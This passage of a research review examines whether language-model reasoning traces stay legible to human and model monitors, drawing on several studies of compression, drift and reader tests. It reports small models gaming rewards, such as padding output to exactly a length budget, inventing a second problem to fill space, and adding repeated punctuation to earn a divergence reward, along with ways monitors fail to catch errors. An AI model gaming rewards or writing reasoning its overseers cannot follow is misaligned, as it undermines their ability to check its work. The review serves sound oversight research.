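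This is a little surprising, since most of a stock phrase takes few bits to encode. The opening word and the repeated check that the phrase introduces probably take more. Massoli and colleagues did not separate these effects.

Their main experiments measured accuracy, length and these markers, so the effect on private vocabulary remains a prediction. The penalty also depends on the choice of $Q$. Massoli and colleagues warn that a weak $Q$ behaves much like a flat penalty, and that a $Q$ from a different model family can penalise formatting that its tokenizer handles differently. Text that gets a low penalty under a Qwen model is predictable to that model, so a person can probably read it.

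### Attempts to produce illegible reasoning

In work described on LessWrong, researchers tried to build small models whose reasoning is illegible but still useful, so that others could study them. They used reinforcement learning on math problems to train Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's output. They varied the sampling temperature, the KL coefficient and the length budget.

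At a temperature of 1.5, with a small bonus for entropy, the smaller model scattered words such as "Schedulers" and "Illuminate" and fragments of Chinese through its solutions to GSM8K problems. Its accuracy stayed level or rose. At a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, the odd tokens were rare or absent. Several of the same odd tokens appeared in independent runs. The reasoning between them was coherent English, and the model seemed to have learned to ignore them.

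Developers sometimes penalise a model for diverging from a reference model, using a KL coefficient to set the size of the penalty. The group reversed the coefficient's sign, which rewarded the model for diverging. The model often solved the problem in plain language and then added hundreds of tokens of repeated punctuation, an easy way to diverge without making the answer wrong. At a low temperature of 0.3, models often stayed fully legible to the end of training, even with the reversed sign.

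Both changes would probably alter the compression ratio. But the strange text in these experiments was not useful, unlike the illegible passages in Jose's larger models, so an unusual ratio would have been a false sign of hidden reasoning.

**Length budget.** Here the group gave the model a target length $b$ and rewarded it according to

$$R = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.002 \times |b - n|$$

where $n$ is the number of tokens it wrote. Suppose the budget is 50 tokens. A correct solution of 270 tokens earns 0.56, and a wrong answer of exactly 50 tokens earns 0. But a problem that needs 600 tokens earns −0.10 even when the answer is correct, so for that problem a wrong guess of the right length is worth more.

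The models behaved roughly as this arithmetic suggests. In a short run with budgets of 10 and 500 tokens, the model used about 270 tokens on the 10-token problems, with 86.5% accuracy against 88.8% on the 500-token problems. With the 500-token budget, it sometimes invented a second problem to fill the space. In a long run with a budget of 50 tokens for every problem, it mostly stopped doing useful calculations and adjusted its output to exactly 50 tokens. When the budget shrank gradually, the model ended at about 180 tokens, but its accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

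None of the length-budget runs produced good examples of reasoning that was both illegible and functional. The group found this somewhat reassuring about token budgets, but noted that larger models or better rewards might give different results. Small models that quickly lose accuracy under a budget are weak evidence about frontier models, which may have much more reasoning ability to compress.

A commenter on the same post described the opposite failure. When they trained Qwen3-4B on prediction-market questions, its reasoning kept getting shorter, so they penalised reasoning outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens. The model began to write vague, barely coherent sentences. A window of 200 to 1,000 tokens gave normal text, and a higher target of about 1,600 tokens gave complete nonsense. The commenter had deleted the logs, so this is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a minimum length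 can produce strange filler when the model has nothing useful to add.

### Compact strings for model readers

A prompt alone can make a model write text that is hard for people to read but usable by other models. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) told models to shorten a document as much as possible for "another equally intelligent LLM". The model could pick the densest word from any language and replace conjunctions and long sentences with symbols or emoji. It also had to keep every detail and make the text understandable to any language model without a codebook. The researchers call the result BabelTele. They applied it to documents, conversations and messages between agents, but did not test it on reasoning traces.

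The longest example is a Chinese court judgment about a property sale. One line of the compact version reads "Δ1 lend qual=>Joint liab", meaning that the first defendant let others use its business qualification and is therefore jointly liable. The text mixes English abbreviations, Chinese legal phrases, dates and emoji. Much of the notation already existed. It uses π for a plaintiff and Δ for a defendant, as American lawyers do, so a lawyer who also reads Chinese could probably follow a good part of the text.

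#### How dense the strings are

Zhu and colleagues measured the perplexity of ten long passages before and after compression. Under Llama-3-8B, it was 9.63 for the original text, 11.32 for an ordinary summary and 176.60 for BabelTele. That is about 3.3 bits per token for the original and 7.5 for BabelTele.

Zhu and colleagues report that BabelTele kept 99.5% of the meaning at 27.9% of the original length. The perplexities come from a different test, but combining them with this ratio gives a rough estimate of how many bits a language model would assign to the compressed text. A text of 1,000 tokens at 3.27 bits per token contains 3,270 bits. If it shrinks to 279 tokens at 7.46 bits each, it still contains about 2,080 bits, or 64% of the original. A developer who pays per token would save 72%, although the number of bits falls by only 36%. Zhu and colleagues also used the Dale–Chall readability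 formula, which treats words outside a list of familiar English ones as difficult. It classed 80% of the words in BabelTele as difficult, compared with 36% in the originals, although a formula made for English prose is bound to score foreign words and symbols badly.

#### How well models recovered the content

The 99.5% is a ratio of multiple-choice scores, so it measures whether readers could still answer the questions, not whether every detail survived. In one test, six models answered questions about long passages that six models had compressed. The results depended heavily on which model did the compressing. Readers kept at least 95% of their original scores with strings from GPT-5.4 but only 74% to 81% with strings from Kimi. In the worst case, DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 94.4% to 69.6%. Guessing among four options gives 25%, so DeepSeek kept only about 64% of its advantage over guessing.

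GPT-5.4 also compressed the least in a separate test, removing about 75% of the text while Gemini 3.1 Pro removed more than 95%. Its strings may have been easier to use because they kept more of the original, regardless of notation.

Compact strings could also take more reasoning to read. DeepSeek averaged 473 reasoning tokens per question with the original passages, 773 with GPT-5.4's strings and 2,493 with Kimi's. Larger models did not consistently read the strings better. Among Qwen models reading Gemini's strings, one with 14 billion parameters lost 15 points and one with 397 billion lost 14.

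Abandoning readability sometimes gained little. In a test of memory for long conversations, accuracy was 64.8% with the original text (about 2,820 tokens per question), 61.1% with a readable summary (1,366 tokens), and 62.5% with BabelTele (1,382 tokens). BabelTele's advantage over ordinary summaries was clearer on heavily compressed meeting transcripts.

#### How well people did

Zhu and colleagues also paid university students to answer questions about either the original passages or the BabelTele versions. The students were less accurate with BabelTele and found it harder, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed accurate on the same material.

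The comparison used only ten passages, with three questions each. Gemini read compact versions it had written itself, which may have given it an advantage that other models would lack. The student test compared only the originals with BabelTele, and a readable summary of the same length might also have lowered the students' scores. The students also had no training in the notation, although readers can learn an unfamiliar style, as Deng reported of Claudish.

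## Tests of whether another reader can follow the trace

A reader test can detect differences that no statistic computed from the text alone can, such as the gap between students and Gemini on the same BabelTele strings in Zhu and colleagues' study.

In a reader test, an experimenter gives all or part of one model's trace to a reader, which can be another model or a person. The reader then does something that should require following the trace, such as solving the problem, predicting the first model's answer or finding a mistake. The experimenter also needs to measure how the reader does without the trace. If a reader solves 40% of the problems alone and 70% with the traces, the traces raise that reader's score by 30 points. It is also useful to test the reader with a plain explanation of the same solutions. If that also brings the score to 70%, the remaining failures come from the difficulty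 of the problems and not from the wording of the traces.

A reader test also estimates part of Shannon's equivocation. If a reader names the writer's answer nine times out of ten, that reader has little uncertainty about the answer after reading the trace.

The result also depends on what the experimenter asks. If a trace contains the private shorthand "48 vistas, 6 looms: 8 wane," a reader asked for the final number can answer 8 without understanding any of the words, so the trace passes the test. Asking what the 8 counts would show that the reader doesn't understand the shorthand.

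### Grading and removing illegible passages

Jose combined a legibility grade with an experiment on the model that wrote the trace. Jose ran 14 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. Ten were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1, R1-Zero, QwQ, Qwen3 and six Claude models) and four were not. A language model graded the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. It graded DeepSeek-R1's traces in portions of about 5,000 characters. A portion that scored 3 was somewhat condensed, and Jose considered text above 5 difficult to monitor. A portion that scored 8 included "Olso, Mom likes y'all base abstracts" shortly before the final answer.

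In Jose's tests, every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek trained R1, almost never did, which suggests that reinforcement learning is the cause. Illegibility was more common late in a trace and on harder questions, even after Jose adjusted for length.

To test whether the strange passages were useful, Jose cut QwQ's traces at the first portion that scored 6 or more and made the model answer from what was left. The number of incorrect answers rose by 36%. This is evidence that the model was using the later text, but the cut also removed any readable steps after that point. Cutting equally long traces of plain English at the same place would probably have caused some of the same loss.

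In another experiment, Jose sampled 100 traces from QwQ for each question and calculated the correlation between legibility and success among them. The correlation was positive for some questions and negative for others, and the average was 0.061, which is close to zero. The two results are compatible because cutting a trace short removes work that the model still needed, whatever its wording, while a model that writes the same work in plain English may do just as well.

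Jose concluded that the illegible text probably has some use but is no more effective than ordinary language. One possible explanation is that training rewards every token in a successful trace, including tokens that carry no meaning and only help trigger the next step. If so, a reader would have no code to learn. Jose's experiment can't show whether this is true, because QwQ was reading its own text, and another model might have gained nothing from the same passages.

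### Giving a weaker model part of the trace

*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* most directly tests whether dense traces are useful to other readers. It uses 84,396 traces from 12 open models on 5,000 competition mathematics problems (MATH), 448 graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and 1,585 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The main readers were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B. Neither was trained specifically to write long reasoning.

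They cut each correct trace after every third sentence. At each cut, the reader received the problem and the trace so far, as if it had written that text itself, and continued for up to 1,024 tokens. If it gave no recognisable answer, a further prompt asked for one. The researchers then averaged the readers' accuracy over 50 equal stages of the trace:

$$\text{transfer score} = \frac{1}{50}\sum_{x} \mu(x)$$

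Here $\mu(x)$ is the readers' accuracy after seeing the first $x$% of the trace, and $x$ runs from 2 to 100 in steps of 2. If readers are right 20% of the time through the first 60% of the trace and always right after that, the score is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 100%, or 52%.

To measure redundancy, a small model turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A sentence counted as redundant if its similarity to any earlier sentence was above 0.85 out of a maximum of 1. As with a compression ratio, more repetition means lower density by this measure.

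#### Where density and usefulness disagree

The table shows the results for seven of the 12 models on MATH.

| Writer | Writer's accuracy | Average tokens | Redundant sentences | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 581 | 4.7% | 34.7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 593 | 11.3% | 39.1% |
| Magistral-Small | 85% | 684 | 9.5% | 34.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 40% | 1,311 | 9.5% | 52.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93% | 2,164 | 27.0% | 60.0% |
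| DeepSeek-R1 | 85% | 3,456 | 15.5% | 54.9% |
| OpenReasoning-32B | 81% | 4,471 | 13.2% | 57.7% |

Across all three problem sets, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, was the most accurate of the 12 models and wrote the least redundant traces. It ranked 11th for transfer, so it was nearly the worst choice for helping weaker readers. DeepSeek-R1 ranked 11th for brevity and eighth for lack of redundancy, but third for transfer.

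The overall rank correlations show the same pattern. A writer's average trace length correlated with its transfer score at 0.68. Accuracy correlated with transfer at −0.39, so the more accurate models tended to write traces that were slightly less useful to weak readers. The overall ranks also give a correlation of about 0.61 between redundancy and transfer, but with only 12 models, this is barely distinguishable from chance.

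Redundancy does not fully explain how well readers do with a trace. QwQ-32B and Magistral-Small had the same redundancy on MATH, but readers did almost 19 points better with QwQ's traces, which were about twice as long. The redundancy score also tends to rise with length, because a sentence near the end of a long trace has more earlier sentences that it could resemble.

The transfer scores seem to conflict with Jose's grades. QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 both wrote illegible passages on science questions, yet weak readers did well with their traces. But the two studies used different parts of the data. Jose found that the illegible text was mostly late in the traces, while the transfer score weights every stage equally. The transfer experiment also excluded traces with wrong answers and stopped the writers at 8,192 tokens, which may have removed some of the strangest text.

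#### Length and copied answers

The design favours long traces because readers see a percentage of each trace rather than a fixed number of tokens. Halfway through an average MATH trace, a reader has seen about 290 tokens from GPT-OSS-120B and about 1,730 from DeepSeek-R1. Some of DeepSeek-R1's advantage may come from its readers having more worked steps to continue from.

The researchers tried to remove this effect by predicting each model's transfer score from its length and ranking the models by how far their actual scores were above or below the prediction. Across all three problem sets, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.73 with the original, and they conclude that transfer measures more than length. On the individual sets, the correlation was 0.80 for LSAT but only 0.41 for MATH and 0.44 for GPQA, and with 12 models neither of the lower figures is reliably different from zero.

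Readers can also copy an answer that the writer has already stated, as Papamichalis and Ruane found in experiments on shortened traces. A program that searched each trace for the first appearance of the correct answer found it before the halfway point in 15.6% of MATH traces. Counting only the stages before the answer appeared lowered Kimi-K2-Thinking's transfer ranking from first to sixth on MATH and from second to ninth on GPQA, so much of its apparent legibility came from stating answers early. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three on all three problem sets and GPT-OSS-120B stayed in the bottom five, so the contrast between them remains.

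A further score measures whether readers' successes are spread evenly along the traces. Let $h(x)$ be the share of traces for which a reader first answers correctly at stage $x$. The score is the entropy of these shares divided by its maximum:

$$\text{evenness} = \frac{\sum_x h(x)\log_2 \frac{1}{h(x)}}{\log_2 50}$$

Evenness is 0 if readers always first succeed at the same stage. If they first succeed equally often at ten of the 50 stages, it is 3.32/5.64, or 59%. The researchers treat evenness as a measure of information density, but its correlation with trace length was −0.91, and the cutting method may be responsible. The first four cuts cover 40% of a 30-sentence trace but only 4% of a 300-sentence trace. A reader that gets the answer right by luck in one of its first attempts will therefore seem to succeed at widely spread stages of short traces and always at the start of long ones.

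#### Different readers

The ranking of writers stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the reader. Llama-3.3-70B solved far more MATH problems on its own than Phi-3-Mini did, but the two models' rankings of the writers correlated at 0.92 on 151 problems. A better reader raises every writer's score without necessarily changing their order.

Relatedness between the reader and the model that wrote the trace had a modest effect. The researchers gave the same traces to Qwen2.5-14B and compared its scores with Phi-3-Mini's. On the MATH problems, Qwen2.5-14B scored 33 points higher than Phi-3-Mini with traces from models built on Qwen and 24 points higher with the others. On GPQA, the differences were 17 and 13 points. This would be expected if models from the same family share some habits of expression, but the experiment can't separate shared wording from shared ways of solving problems.

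#### Following a trace and checking it

A monitor has to notice when reasoning goes wrong, which is a different task from continuing correct reasoning. The researchers therefore gave weak models complete traces and asked whether each was fully correct. Some of the wrong traces were real failures on problems that most of the writers got wrong. To make the others, Gemini 2.5 Pro inserted a subtle mistake into a correct trace and carried it through to a wrong answer.

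On MATH, Phi-3-Mini was a better monitor for writers with high transfer scores. The correlation between transfer and precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for inserted mistakes and 0.87 for genuine ones. Phi-3-Mini caught 81% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong traces and 35% of GPT-OSS-120B's when the mistakes were genuine, compared with 83% and 77% when they were inserted. The two models failed on partly different problems, so some of the gap on genuine mistakes may come from the kind of mistakes they made rather than how they wrote.

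The relationship was weak or absent elsewhere. Llama-3.2-1B did worse than chance at detecting inserted MATH mistakes and caught fewer of them when the writer had a high transfer score. On GPQA, no monitor did much better than chance, and the correlations disappeared once the researchers controlled for length. Phi-3-Mini caught none of Kimi-K2-Thinking's own wrong answers on GPQA, although Kimi's traces were among the easiest to continue. The researchers attribute the failures on GPQA to the monitors' lack of scientific knowledge. A reader who doesn't know the relevant chemistry can follow a fluent explanation without noticing that it is false.

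### Guessing the answer without the question

Sullivan and Koller also gave partial traces to other models, but they hid the question and asked the readers to predict the writer's answer, whether or not it was correct. They used the results as a proxy for language drift, which they define as the KL divergence between human language and a model's output.

#### The three theorems

Their proofs depend on simplifying assumptions. Prompts, traces, answers and vocabulary are finite. Human language, the training examples and the model each give every possible trace and answer at least a tiny probability. For every problem, some answers are more likely to be correct than others. Training produces a series of model versions in which the reward never falls (for reinforcement learning) or the error never rises (for supervised fine-tuning).

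Outcome-based reward allows unlimited drift. The proof gradually mixes the original model with a hypothetical one that writes whatever trace humans would be least likely to write, then always gives the best answer. As the mixture shifts toward the hypothetical model, the reward never falls, but the probability of ordinary human traces approaches zero and the KL divergence grows without limit.

Supervised fine-tuning limits how unlikely the training examples can become, because the model has to keep predicting them at least as well as before. This limit depends on the starting model and on how far the examples are from human language, and it could be high.

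Any limit a developer sets on drift also limits reward, because some model just beyond the limit earns a higher average reward. This is because the best possible model gives only the most likely answer, while people sometimes give others. Suppose a model writes exactly the traces that people write, and people answer one problem wrong 10% of the time. The table shows the model's drift on that problem.

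| How often the model answers wrongly | Drift (bits) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 1% | 0.21 |
| One time in a million | 1.52 |
| Never | Infinite |

The reasoning is equally readable in all four rows, and only the accuracy changes. Sullivan and Koller concede that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers, but they still count it as language drift. They infer that developers may not be able to make frontier models' traces easier to monitor without reducing performance. The theorem alone does not support this, because the drift it describes can occur without any change in a trace's wording.

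Sullivan and Koller point out that when DeepSeek penalised R1-Zero for mixing languages, its traces became more readable but its performance fell. However, when Jose compared repeated attempts by QwQ, the less legible traces were no more successful than the clearer ones. Sullivan and Koller did not test the third theorem experimentally, and they do not claim to know how much reward a developer would lose in practice by limiting drift.

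#### The partial-trace test

The experiments used three base models (models without further training as assistants), each trained on GSM8K separately with reinforcement learning and with supervised fine-tuning. Five runs of each combination gave 30 trained models. Three small models from the Llama, Qwen and OLMo families then read each trace cut off at ten points, from no text to the first 90%.

One example is a trace that adds $12 for notebooks and $4 for pens to reach $16. A reader who has seen about 60% of the trace can usually work out the total. If the words had private meanings or steps were missing, the reader would need more of the trace or would never succeed.

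The table gives the difference between the two kinds of training as the area under a curve across the ten cuts. A negative number means readers found the traces from reinforcement learning harder to predict. Sullivan and Koller chose model versions with similar accuracy for the "matched" columns.

| Writer | Accuracy after reinforcement learning | Accuracy after supervised fine-tuning | Outside readers | Outside readers, matched | Sibling readers | Sibling readers, matched |
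|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.28 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.39 |

The outside readers had more trouble following Llama's and Gemma's traces after reinforcement learning, even after matching for accuracy. For Qwen, which mostly had to learn to stop, there was almost no difference, as Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis about new behaviour predicts.

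The size of the effect is less clear, because the paper does not state the scale of the curve's horizontal axis. If the axis ran from 0 to 0.9, Qwen's 0.56 with sibling readers would require an average gap of about 62 percentage points, which is implausible when readers can hardly guess anything from the first few cuts. If each cut counts as one unit, Llama's −0.24 would be an average gap of two or three points, a small loss of legibility.

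The sibling readers were the other four models trained the same way from the same starting point. After reinforcement learning, the Llama models predicted each other's answers less well than the supervised Llama models did, and the same was true of the Gemma models. Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run had drifted in its own direction, so a monitor might be unable to follow a model's reasoning even if it had the same training.

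This is plausible, but two other factors could contribute. The supervised models all learned to imitate the same written solutions, which gives them a common style. A sibling's arithmetic skill also affects its guesses. The Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning were the most accurate in the study and the best at reading each other. Matching for accuracy reduced Qwen's advantage from 0.56 to 0.39.

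#### Wordy traces that score badly

The example traces do not look like shorthand. For a problem about buying two pairs of shoes for each of three children, the supervised Llama model wrote two short calculations. The model trained with reinforcement learning used about five times as many characters to do the same work, with phrases such as "the total number of shoes for John's 3 children". A person can follow this easily. A collection of such traces would probably have a lower compression ratio than the supervised ones because the wording is repetitive. Someone who watched only for a rising ratio would then see no sign of drift.

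The readers may have struggled for reasons other than unfamiliar language. In one trace, the model subtracts two jewels from 25 but writes "2 - 25 = 23". A reader who takes the equation literally would expect a negative number. In a Gemma trace, a wrong addition midway makes the final total hard to predict. Both errors count as poor legibility in the test, although the words keep their ordinary meanings.

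Hiding the question prevents the reader from ignoring the trace and solving the problem alone, so the score better reflects what the trace contains. But it also penalises a trace for leaving out facts from the question, such as the number of children, even though a reader who could see the question wouldn't need the trace to repeat them. The weak-to-strong study showed its readers the question, so the two tests could rank the same terse trace differently.

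Sullivan and Koller also checked whether the writers depended on their own traces. When they replaced a trace with one of similar length from another problem, the writer gave its original answer a much lower probability, so the answer depended at least partly on what the trace said. But Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that their models were small and trained on a single set of arithmetic problems, and that none wrote traces as hard to read as those of some frontier models.

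### Reusing GPT-6 Astra's compact traces

Luo and colleagues carried out a similar test on much stronger models, including Astra, whose traces had the highest compression ratios in their comparison. They gave a reader another model's complete trace for a competition mathematics problem, without the final response. The reader had to answer immediately, with its own reasoning switched off. They chose readers with a wide range of ability.

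Every reader was nearly as accurate with the traces from GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 as the model that wrote them. With Astra's traces, strong readers came close to Astra's accuracy and weaker ones fell short, most of all Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Even the weaker readers did better with Astra's compact traces than without any reasoning.

A model's ability did not fully determine how much it recovered from Astra's traces. GPT-5.4 Nano and DeepSeek-V4-Flash have similar scores when they solve the problems themselves, but they recovered different amounts. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model's size and training may also matter.

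Weak readers sometimes failed to give an answer that was already in the trace. Luo and colleagues interpret this as a limit on understanding, with readers below a certain ability unable to follow a compressed trace. The readers may instead have failed to recognise which of several numbers was the conclusion. A longer trace would mark it with a phrase such as "so the answer is", which Astra tends to omit. Letting the readers reason before they answered would have helped to show whether they could fill in the missing steps.

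Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment did not isolate compression as the cause, because the traces also differed in content, correctness and style. As a closer test, they propose writing out the steps that Astra left implicit in its traces. If compression is the problem, weak readers should recover most of their lost accuracy and strong readers should gain little.

The result broadly agrees with the weak-to-strong study, where the concise GPT-OSS-120B helped weak readers less than the wordier DeepSeek-R1 did. Both results are consistent with the idea that a terse trace is like a short program that runs only on a reader with the right background. Neither experiment tested whether the readers were missing particular words or steps.

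### From model readers to people

A model may follow a trace that people cannot, as Gemini did with the BabelTele strings. Language models learn from much of the same text and often from each other's output, so they may share abbreviations and habits that no person has learned. Qwen readers' better results with Qwen-based writers may be a mild case of this.

People may also be able to follow traces that a small model cannot. The readers in Sullivan and Koller's experiments were models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, and an adult who remembers school arithmetic would probably do better on the shoe problem. A low score from such a small model can mean that it is bad at arithmetic rather than that the trace is hard to follow.

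Length probably also affects people and models differently. A model can read a trace of thousands of tokens in seconds. OpenReasoning-32B's traces on GPQA averaged 6,816 tokens, or roughly 5,000 words, which would take a person over 20 minutes at an ordinary reading speed and longer if they checked the equations. GPT-OSS-120B's averaged 1,262 tokens, about four minutes of reading. The weak-to-strong study found that longer traces were more useful, but its researchers also cite work on the mental load that wordiness places on human readers, and they caution that legibility for models could differ from legibility for people.

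In their study, two people also marked the points in 60 traces where the reasoning switched approaches. Both people read 20 of the traces, and their rankings of those 20 by number of switches had a correlation of 0.91. The correlation between their counts and a language model's was 0.72, although the exact counts often differed, especially on the logic puzzles. People could evidently follow the general course of these traces well enough to agree, but words such as "wait" and "alternatively" mark many of the switches, so a reader could find them without understanding the argument.

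*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* also cites a 2025 study by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati that asked people whether reasoning traces were interpretable. Such ratings measure how clear a trace seems, but readers can find a trace clear and still misunderstand it, for example if it uses "verified" to mean only "looks plausible".

A stronger test would give people the original trace or a plain-language version of the same reasoning and ask them to predict the model's next step, find inserted mistakes and explain particular terms. It should let them practise and record how long they take. It should also ask how confident they are in each answer, because a reader puzzled by "marinade" knows to ask for help, but the agent who read "buy" instead of "bay" in the wool dealer's telegram had no reason to doubt his reading.
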